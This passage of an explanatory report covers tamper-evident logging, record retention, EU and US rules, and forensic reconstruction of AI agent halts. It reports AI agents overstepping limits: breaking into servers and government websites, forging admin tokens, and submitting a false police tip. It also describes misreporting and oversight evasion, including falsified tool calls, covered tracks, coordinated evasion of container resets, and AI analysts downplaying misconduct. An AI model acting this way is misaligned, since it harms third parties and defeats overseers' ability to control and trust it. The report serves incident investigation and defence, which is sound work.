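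The operator should therefore anchor the order to stop, the confirmation and the decision on resuming as soon as each is written. Three extra anchors cost less than a cent on a layer-2 network. Even on Ethereum they cost about $21, which is affordable for a rare event. Brömme likewise recommends immediately anchoring high-impact events, such as privilege changes and signs of an incident, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches.

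Like the log entry, the anchor must not delay the stop. The monitor's machine should send it, because an operator who isolates a dangerous agent often cuts the agent's network connection first.

However, an extra anchor reveals that something has happened. A competitor could notice it on a public blockchain, and an agent with internet access could look there to find out whether a monitor had caught it. Anchors at fixed, short intervals would conceal the halt but leave its record open to tampering for a few more seconds. Sending the immediate anchor privately to a counterparty avoids both problems.

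Anchoring can also fail or stall. Many layer-2 networks depend on one computer to order transactions, and while it is down, the agent keeps working and the backlog of unanchored records keeps growing. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator could delay its anchors on purpose, and that only an outside watcher would notice. A counterparty that expects a log head every ten minutes can detect such delays with a simple alarm.

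### When the cryptography ages

A lawsuit over a halt may outlast the algorithms that protect the record. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, described no immediate threat to the public, and said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. On 3 December, NIST (2026) had said that it remained confident in those standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

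Specialists disagree about which algorithms are weak. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency published advice asking operators to list certain algorithms in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves underlie Ed25519, a signature scheme that many logs and witnesses use. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because the agency's older guidance already preferred the same larger curves and keys. The public documents don't settle the question, so anyone who has to keep halt records for years is safer assuming that Ed25519 signatures may need replacing.

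If Valsorda is right, a log's hash chains, Merkle trees and keyed tags would still work, because they don't use elliptic curves. But the signatures that show who approved a restart, and those of witnesses and timestamp authorities, might become forgeable. A genuine signature from 2026 would then look the same as one forged later and backdated.

The remedy is to obtain a new timestamp while the old signature is still believable:

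1. In 2026, an engineer signs a halt record with Ed25519.
2. In 2027, the operator gets a timestamp that covers the record and the signature, from an authority that uses ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards.
3. In 2031, someone publishes a practical way to forge Ed25519 signatures.
4. In 2035, an investigator checks the timestamp and finds that the signature existed four years before the attack became public.

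The operator has to add another timestamp before ML-DSA weakens in turn, and each new timestamp has to cover all the earlier ones. Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, defines a format for these chains of timestamps. If the hash function is weakening, the operator also has to rehash the original entries with a stronger one, so it needs the entries and not just their fingerprints.

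Someone may be able to use an attack before it becomes public. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their exact discovery dates, and other groups may have found the same weaknesses without announcing them. Operators should therefore renew at the first credible warning, and December's warnings seem credible enough.

The log's format should make algorithms easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the ability to change algorithms has become the real test of readiness. Schemes described as post-quantum may still be vulnerable, as the attack on HAWK that Anthropic reported in July shows. Each signature should carry a label for its algorithm, and the format should allow several signatures on one log head. An operator could then sign with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and if one were known to be broken, a verifier could rely on the other.

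*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the format that witnesses use, already has such labels and recommends ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard, for new systems. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Signing all 864,000 daily events in the earlier example would add about 2.1 GB a day, nearly five times the size of the log. Signing only the 8,640 log heads would add 21 MB, and a Merkle tree would still connect every entry to a signed head, so the larger signatures are a poor reason to delay.

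Software for the change is available, though some of it is new. transparency.dev reports that TrustFabric's test witnesses already return ML-DSA-44 signatures, and that its log software will eventually stop supporting older signature types. An archive of halt records should therefore include the public keys for the old signatures and a program that can check them.

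## How long to keep records, and what the rules require

Renewing a log's signatures doesn't help if the operator has already deleted the log. For some AI systems the law sets a minimum retention period, but incidents can take longer than that to surface. The law also requires much less of a log than someone investigating a halt would want.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, or AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work.

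Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar. Neither article explicitly requires a record of who pressed the button or why. A regulator could argue that Article 12 covers stops because they are relevant to risk, which seems a fair reading, but the text doesn't settle it.

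Providers must keep these logs for at least six months under activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and deployers must do the same under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The period must be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Both duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically and that the company controls. They may not cover a supervisor's typed reason for a halt, because a person wrote it, or a gateway vendor's copy, because the vendor holds it. An operator that relies on such records should secure them by contract.

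None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Older guides, including the first version of Sharif's draft log format, still give August 2026.

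### Reporting deadlines

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have similar rules for developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 if someone died; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026, but see below |
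| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |

It is unclear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Article 73 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define the high-risk systems it covers are in Section 1, which is postponed.

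Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to Article 73, does not cover that duty. A voluntary EU code of practice for these models asks companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, ten times the minimum for logs.

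All of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report very late and still meet them. The record should therefore include both when the system stopped and when a person first saw the alert.

The European Commission's *Article 73* also restricts what a provider may do after reporting. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it doesn't need their permission. This applies only to investigations, so it shouldn't delay an emergency stop. It could well apply to restarting an agent to see whether a fault recurs, because a restart can erase the agent's state. An initial report may be incomplete, which makes it easier to notify the authorities first and investigate afterwards.

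SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. A model that falsified its own log might qualify, but most of the log editing described so far probably would not.

### What the rules leave out

The AI laws require logs or reports, but none explicitly requires the protections that make a halt record trustworthy. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, is much more specific.

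| Rule | Logs | Tamper protection | Crash survival | Reason for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No operational log | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes | Yes, method left open | Yes | Yes, in broad categories |

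Article 15 of the AI Act requires in general terms that high-risk systems be robust and secure, and a court might decide that this covers their logs. But an operator could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a plain text file that any administrator can edit.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the formal draft stage in 2025. An ISO standard is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, could eventually have more legal weight, because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. That presumption applies only once the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal.

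The clearest demand for tamper evidence comes from an IETF draft on agent identity and authorisation, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00. Zhao quotes its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". An IETF working group has adopted the draft, which gives it more standing than Sharif's individual proposal, but it is still work in progress. Zhao notes that "MUST" applies to people who implement the draft and creates no legal duty. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a tamper-evident log that meets this minimum could still omit the recipient of an email the agent was sending when someone stopped it.

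A buyer or insurer that wants these protections before the law requires them can write them into a contract.

### Setting a period from detection delay

Six months is a legal minimum, and an operator needs some other basis for choosing its own period. The main consideration is how long an incident might go unnoticed:

retention period ≥ detection delay + time to suspend deletion + margin

Two disclosures by Anthropic give an idea of the first term. On 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic may have found the tip somewhat earlier, so 81 days is an upper limit on its detection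 delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the police learned of the tip, groups the behaviour it found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
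- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It said in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A log that covered only halts would probably have missed these actions, so the retention period has to apply to ordinary action logs too.

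Keeping logs for six months would have been just long enough for the Philadelphia case. An operator that deleted its logs on schedule would have erased the July entries on 18 January 2027, 103 days after the police heard about them. The entries would have been gone before a lawsuit filed that spring.

The second case took longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed it. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained the incident. The shortest possible gap, from 31 January to 1 August, is 182 days, so deleting the transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence. The AI Act's six-month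 minimum wouldn't have applied to an internal test like this one, but the case shows that six months can be too short.

From 1 January to 31 August is 242 days. Allowing two weeks to suspend deletion and a margin of half the delay:

242 + 14 + 121 = 377 days

An operator might round this up to 13 months, but the margin is a guess. The evidence is only two cases from one company, and known delays are biased downwards because they exclude incidents that are still undiscovered or whose logs are gone. An operator with better monitoring could justify a shorter period, preferably by testing how long staff take to notice planted incidents.

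Storage is rarely a good reason to keep logs for only a short time. At 10 events a second and 512 bytes an event, 13 months of logs take up about 175 GB. The halt entries alone would fit in a few megabytes, so the operator can keep them for years, at least until the deadline for suing over the halt has passed.

Old logs have also become easier to use. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

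A second writer needs to keep its record as long as the first writer does, because investigators can compare the two only while both exist. The Philadelphia police found the false tip among their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Many systems delete spam after 30 days, and if this one had, the only outside copy would have been gone by late August.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

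Logs of an agent's work often contain personal data, such as names in emails. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it and gives people a right to request erasure. Exceptions include data that a law requires an organisation to keep. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An operator that keeps personal data for longer should be able to explain why.

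Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to separate each entry's sensitive content, or payload, from the fields that the chain protects. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, encrypts the payloads and includes only their fingerprints in the chain. When a payload is older than the retention period, the gateway clears it, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. The row stays, so the chain can still be verified.

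Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. His gateway clears the encrypted data instead. All payloads share one master key, so destroying it would make every payload unreadable at once. Clearing the live database leaves backups that the master key can still open, and data can't be cleared from write-once media or storage under a retention lock. Destroying a key avoids both problems, but to delete data on a schedule this way, an operator needs many keys, such as one per entry or one per person per month.

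The fingerprint needs some care as well. If the payload is a phone number and the chain contains its plain hash, a graphics card can hash every ten-digit number in seconds and find the match. Adding a salt, which is a long random value, prevents this. For a payload m and a salt s:

d = H(s ‖ m)

The procedure has five steps:

1. The writer generates a new key and salt, and computes d.
2. It encrypts the payload and the salt together.
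3. It adds d to the chain, along with the fields that will stay readable.
4. A separate key store holds the key and its destruction date.
5. On that date, the key store destroys the key, including any backups of it, and the writer records this in the log.

The readable fields can't be deleted later without breaking the chain, so they shouldn't contain personal data, which is easy to overlook. For example, Kodathala's gateway logs a reason for each decision, and for a refused file that reason can include the file's path, which may contain somebody's name.

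Once the key is gone, an investigator looking at the invented halt from the earlier sections could still see when the monitor stopped the agent, which rule fired, and when each process ended. The investigator could no longer see which files were in the archive or how the agent explained the upload. Nor could they check whether a copy of the payload found elsewhere was genuine, because that requires the salt. A plain hash would allow the check, but it would also make short payloads guessable. For a halt record, it seems best to leave the times, halt type, rule, process numbers and exit codes readable, and to encrypt the rest.

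Someone who wants to hide a record can also destroy it and claim the deletion was scheduled. The operator should put its retention rule in the log's first entry and anchor it with an outside party. An investigator can then check the date each key was destroyed against the rule, and ask about any key destroyed early.

### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that an investigation or a lawsuit may need. The GDPR allows this, because its right to erasure doesn't cover data that an organisation needs to establish or defend legal claims.

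Timing matters more when an operator deletes records by destroying their keys, because nobody can undo that. An operator that destroyed its keys 60 days after the false tip of 18 July would have done so on 16 September, three weeks before the police knew there was anything to preserve. The hold should therefore come before the analysis. An operator could place one automatically whenever a monitor or a person halts an agent, or when the cause of a halt is unknown, and let it lapse after a few months if nobody extends it.

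The hold has to reach the key store as well as the log. It also has to reach everyone else with part of the evidence, such as the model provider and the team that runs the process log. For the invented halt, the entry might read:

```
Sequence number:  21240
Entry type:       legal hold
Event identifier: halt-7c41e09b
Covers:           entries 20100 to 21229 and their keys;
                  network capture 5521
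Reason:           archive may contain customer data
Ordered by:       legal-counsel-2
Notice sent to:   key store; model provider;
                  process-log team
Next review:      2027-02-18
```

The hold should start with log entries from well before the halt, because the cause may be recorded there. It shouldn't cover the whole log without a good reason, since each extra entry may contain data about people unconnected with the incident. If someone whose data is under the hold asks for erasure, the operator can restrict access to the data, explain the delay, and destroy the encryption key when the hold ends.

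## Reconstructing a halt from the records

After a legal hold preserves the records, an investigator has to work out from them what stopped the system and how far the evidence supports each part of the answer. The order of the work matters because a careless early step can destroy evidence needed later.

### Securing the evidence

The investigator first stops further writes, because a machine can stay busy long after its agent has halted. Log rotation deletes old files, a supervising program restarts the agent, a cleanup job removes stopped containers, and jobs that the agent scheduled still run. If the machine is virtual, an operator pauses it instead of shutting it down, which would erase its memory. Nothing inside a paused virtual machine can write, and most hypervisors can then save its memory and disk together. Nobody can pause a physical machine this way, so the investigator turns off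 automatic restarts and deletions, disconnects the machine from the network, and copies its memory while it runs.

Investigators should collect data that will soon disappear before data on disk. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, puts memory, running processes and network connections first, then temporary files, disks, logs on other machines, and backups. After a halt, memory may contain log entries that were never written to disk and processes that the halt failed to stop. Records held by other companies can be just as short-lived, so investigators should request them in order of deletion date, earliest first.

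Inspecting a live machine can change the evidence. Wijk and colleagues describe how some of the July agents left scripts that posted to the agents' message board when a program opened a certain file. The scripts were meant to gather information about the program that scored the agents, but an investigator who opened the file could have set them off too. An intruder with administrator rights may also have replaced the machine's own tools, such as the command that lists processes. It is safer to collect evidence through the hypervisor, or with tools from a trusted disk.

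The investigator then copies each disk in full, including the space that holds deleted files, through a device that blocks writes to the original. Matching hashes show that the copy is exact. A solid-state drive may clear deleted data by itself, so a later hash of the same drive can differ even if nobody has touched it. The first copy and its hash therefore serve as the reference, and someone outside the operator should receive the hash the same day. The investigator does all further work on copies.

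### From copies to a timeline

The investigator next checks every entry's hash, tag or signature and compares the log with each anchor. This usually verifies only a range of entries. For example, entries 1 to 20,800 might match a log head that an insurer already held, while entries 20,801 to 20,816 fall in the exposure window. If the end of the log is damaged, they classify the damage before drawing conclusions from what is missing.

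After reconciling the different writers' records in both directions, the investigator corrects the clocks, because uncorrected times can put events in the wrong order. Suppose an operator's console logs an order to stop at 10:15:30.200, and the agent's server logs a crash at 10:15:30.050. The crash seems to have come first. To compare the clocks, the investigator finds an exchange of messages that both machines timed:

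| | Event | Clock | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Console sends a request | Console | 10:14:00.000 |
| t₂ | Server receives it | Server | 10:13:59.610 |
| t₃ | Server replies | Server | 10:13:59.630 |
| t₄ | Console receives the reply | Console | 10:14:00.040 |

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2 = (−0.390 − 0.410) ÷ 2 = −0.400 seconds

The server's clock is an estimated 0.4 seconds behind the console's. The two messages spent a total of 20 milliseconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 10 milliseconds. On the console's clock, the crash came at 10:15:30.450, a quarter of a second after the order. The order therefore came first and may have caused the crash.

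Clocks also drift, so the investigator should use an exchange close in time to the halt, or one from before the halt and one from after. The original readings stay in the evidence, and the corrected times go in a separate column.

Each row of the timeline gives an event, its corrected time and margin of error, the writer, and the entry number. If two events' margins overlap, their order is unknown unless something else establishes it. For example, a machine can't receive a command before another machine has sent it.

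### Three verdicts

Before reading the records, the investigator should state each claim so that evidence can settle it. Zhao requires four elements: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a decision rule. The claim "Every halt order in March ended all the agent's processes within ten seconds" could meet these requirements once someone has named the records, but "Our agent is safe" does not.

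Zhao's rule has three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete for the period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms.
- Undecidable: neither of these is true. The investigator then names the missing record.

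One of Zhao's invented cases shows why the condition about absences matters. An agent sends an email that needs a person's approval, and no surviving record shows that anyone approved it. But the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so someone may have approved it. The verdict is undecidable, and the lost log becomes a separate finding about poor record-keeping.

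In another case, the mail gateway recorded one more email than appears in the agent's signed log. A person may have sent the extra email from the same account, so this case also can't be decided until another record identifies the sender.

An operator could avoid an unfavourable finding by losing the log that would support it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the necessary information. US federal courts partly address this problem in civil cases, where a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that failed to preserve them and intended to deprive the other side of them.

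Zhao wrote the rule for claims about every action in a period and has not tested it on real records. Investigators of a halt also ask about single events, such as whether an operator's order stopped the agent, and the rule adapts fairly easily to these. A record of the order and an independent record of the processes ending because of it would support the claim that the order stopped the agent. A complete log of orders with none at that time would contradict it.

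### Chain of custody and the courts

The chain of custody is the written history of a piece of evidence, from collection to courtroom. It lists who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. An entry for a disk image might read:

```
Item:            E-014, disk image of records-agent-07's host
SHA-256:         4be2...77d1
Copied by:       examiner-1, 2026-11-18 16:20 UTC
Method:          hardware write blocker; full disk
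Witness:         customer-auditor-2
Stored:          evidence store B, sealed bag 3391
Transferred:     2026-11-19 09:05 UTC, to laboratory-2
Hash on arrival: 4be2...77d1 (matches)
```

Matching hashes make a digital chain of custody stronger than a physical one, but only from the first hash onward. For the July evidence, the chain starts with OpenAI, whose staff extracted the transcripts and the message board. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators published a hash of this material, so someone who receives a copy later can't confirm that it matches what the investigators read.

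The investigators' own notes also needed to link each quotation to its source. After leaving OpenAI's premises, Wijk and colleagues could no longer tell which agent had produced one piece of reasoning they quote. Writing the transcript and entry numbers beside each quotation would have prevented this.

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a log must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a machine record, the party can describe the system and show that it gives accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify this in writing, and certify a copy by its hash, after giving the other side a fair chance to object. Meeting this low standard gets the log admitted as genuine, but the jury still decides whether to believe it. Judges often treat a gap in the chain of custody as a reason to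 give evidence less weight rather than to exclude it.

Hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, is a separate obstacle. Several US appeals courts have held that data a machine generates by itself is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. A halt record contains both machine-generated data, such as an exit code, and a person's statements, such as the reason an engineer typed. The engineer's reason can still be admissible as a business record if someone with knowledge recorded it at about the time of the halt, as a regular practice. An explanation that a lawyer drafted a week later would probably not qualify. The agent's own explanation doesn't fit well as either machine-generated data or a person's statement.

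English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Post Office used data from Horizon, an accounting system with serious faults, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, and Parliament quashed many of the convictions in 2024. The defendants could hardly prove a fault in a system that only the Post Office could inspect. A company harmed by an AI agent would be in much the same position if the operator's log were the only evidence.

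Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, a timestamp from a provider with official "qualified" status carries a legal presumption that the date is accurate and the data unchanged. An operator that expects disputes in Europe therefore has a good reason to use such a provider for its anchors.

### What OpenAI halted in June and July 2026

OpenAI and the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, both published their reports on the July attack on 26 August. The account of how staff responded comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators had agreed with the company on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the effect of the test, but not what staff did. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

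The first decision came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. It says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, which responders had identified more than a week earlier.

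On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the server unavailable. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access. They followed good practice by taking the server offline, preserving its storage and revoking the agents' credentials. OpenAI then started a fresh server. It told Wijk and colleagues that this had erased the old messages, but the preserved storage may still contain them. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the server change, and no messages from between 26 June and 6 July. A hashed copy of the preserved storage would have shown them how the agents' cooperation began.

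The final shutdowns started on 19 July. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read the 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account. OpenAI says it later connected the alert to ExploitGym, but doesn't say when. A log entry made at that moment would show whether the delay came from understanding the alert or from stopping the runs.

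By 20 July OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. By 23 July it had received reports that all workloads using the main research model's family were shut down. But it stopped training and inference for the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family still receiving a little traffic. These later shutdowns make the 23 July reports look false, but we can't be certain because OpenAI does not say when the last version started running or what it counted as a workload.

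| Date (UTC) | Event | Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff advise against stopping a run | Who decided, and on what evidence? | A signed entry for the decision not to halt |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline | Which evaluations paused, and when? | An order and a confirmation for each evaluation |
| 19 July, 17:11 | Someone deletes cluster resources that agents had created | Was it an agent or a responder? | The cluster's audit log, with the account behind each deletion |
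| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping runs | When did the last run end? | Process exits recorded outside the harness |
| 23 July | Staff report a model family shut down | Was anything still running? | An inventory of running models, with start times |

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This should lead to more halts and more decisions not to halt, so the reasons for both will need recording.

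### The evidence the outside investigators had

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the message board's address, so the records would omit agents that took part without using the board and messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. A complete list of runs from the program that started them would have let the investigators check what the search had missed.

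Their test of completeness was sound, but the sample was small. They found the action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, so the transcripts could plausibly contain anywhere from about 86% to 97% of the board's activity.

Container resets caused part of the loss. The investigators first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the activity, then lowered the figure to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change, so readers can't check it. A model gateway outside the containers would have kept the erased exchanges.

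The records also lacked times for individual actions, which was a more avoidable problem. The investigators estimated them by spreading the steps evenly between two known times. Suppose an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 20 steps between. This method puts the end of the fifth step at 10:05. But if the first step was a command that ran for 15 minutes and the other steps took equal time, the fifth ended at about 10:16.

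OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing power available. It did supply exact times for 20 actions as a check, and the estimates for actions between known times were accurate to within a few minutes. The exact times evidently existed somewhere, and storing one with each transcript entry would have made the reconstruction unnecessary.

According to OpenAI, Artifactory accepted a forged administrator token at 08:46 on 13 July, and staff copied the message board on 20 July. An agent could probably have altered old messages at any point in that week, which is longer than the day between the cluster takeover and the copying. Wijk and colleagues saw only failed attempts to edit messages, but they had no transcripts from the later break-in. A log head saved outside Artifactory before 13 July would have exposed any later change to the messages posted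 before it was saved.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. OpenAI states that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders or monitors see. That could still be true if no grader or monitor was reading these transcripts, but the statement would then offer no reassurance about the transcripts themselves. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, and that it has since extended this monitoring to evaluations.

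The two reports may also describe different attempts, since OpenAI's statement covers only those it observed. Someone could settle this by comparing three records of one falsified call: the investigators' transcript, the log that a grader or monitor would read, and an outside record of the command that actually ran.

### The stop on 12 July

Neither report explains why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. There is good evidence that they did stop, because many transcripts end at that point and activity on the board fell afterwards. All eleven agents that an AI analyst ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning.

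Individual budgets are an unlikely cause. The agents came from two batches with different start times, and the investigators saw no agent mention a shared deadline. A container reset is also unlikely, because resets returned an agent to an earlier state instead of ending its run. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed the agents.

The agents may have caused the stop themselves. On 9 July, seven of them stopped within five minutes while some were running a risky experiment on their own systems. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment was responsible.

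One agent posted regular heartbeat updates to the board so that the others could time container resets. The time in its first message works out to 20:59:38 on 11 July, and the updates stopped early the next morning. The investigators had the impression that a reset had stopped them, but did not look into it closely. Comparing the time of the last update with the time of the mass stop would be a quick way to test this.

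The two reports are not enough to determine the cause. The log of the scheduler, the program that starts and ends evaluation runs, is the record most likely to settle it. It should show whether an order arrived, which account sent it, and how each run exited. The ends of the transcripts might also help, but some transcripts stop too early. In three cases, a message appeared on the board between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after its likely author's transcript ended.

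### AI systems as analysts

Most of the July transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Three people could not read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated the examples they found from 1 to 5, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

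The analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls. A later search for tampering found many of them but missed several that the investigators knew about. This fits AI readers' poor record of spotting altered logs.

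The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analyst, describing the agent that submitted a malicious change under an innocent title, did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the main analyst created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught any. The investigators could have had another developer's model separately analyze at least a sample of the records, then compared the results.

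Planting known events is a good way to measure what an analyst misses. If a search finds all 60 planted events, its miss rate for events of that kind is probably below 5%, because a search that missed 5% would find all 60 only about one time in twenty. The difficulty is making the planted events as hard to find as real ones. The investigator should also save the prompts, the model version and the output, and require an entry number for every finding so a person can check it.

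US courts may eventually ask for something similar. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. Under the draft, machine-generated analysis offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires enough data and a reliable method, properly applied.

### An inquiry limited to public records

In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) examined a different set of incidents with far less access, using only public data. Their security company, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours on reports that OpenAI agents had targeted Australian government websites and other organisations between March and September.

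Much of the evidence came from services that had kept records for other reasons. Web archives had stored some of the agents' requests, and a public scanning service had published reports on pages that the agents asked it to open. Someone had also saved a copy of a wiki page on which an agent asked for help, although an administrator later deleted the original. These services had kept a second record of the agents' activity, which neither OpenAI nor its agents controlled.

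Other evidence had been erased or was inaccessible. The agents had opened private accounts on a website analytics service, which hid their searches, and had created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). Majid and colleagues concluded that without these records, public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. Applying Zhao's rule to their main findings gives the following results.

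| Claim | Verdict from public records | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached websites still under development | Supported; some requests returned data | None needed |
| A malformed query made a US education database release extra records | Undecidable; the archives show only the attempt | The database's query log |
| Agents obtained sensitive data | Undecidable | The target websites' server logs |
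| Agents hid their activity deliberately | Undecidable | OpenAI's transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |

These verdicts could change quickly if OpenAI or the affected organisations shared their records. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news agency AFP that most of the activity the company had reviewed involved routine research, so OpenAI evidently has records of at least some of the runs.

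The target websites' logs are more urgent because they may be expiring. In June, OpenAI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The portal contained private information, but the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Australia's prime minister said officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. By then, a self-deleting inbox from June would have been empty for weeks, and any server log kept for only 60 days would have been deleted.
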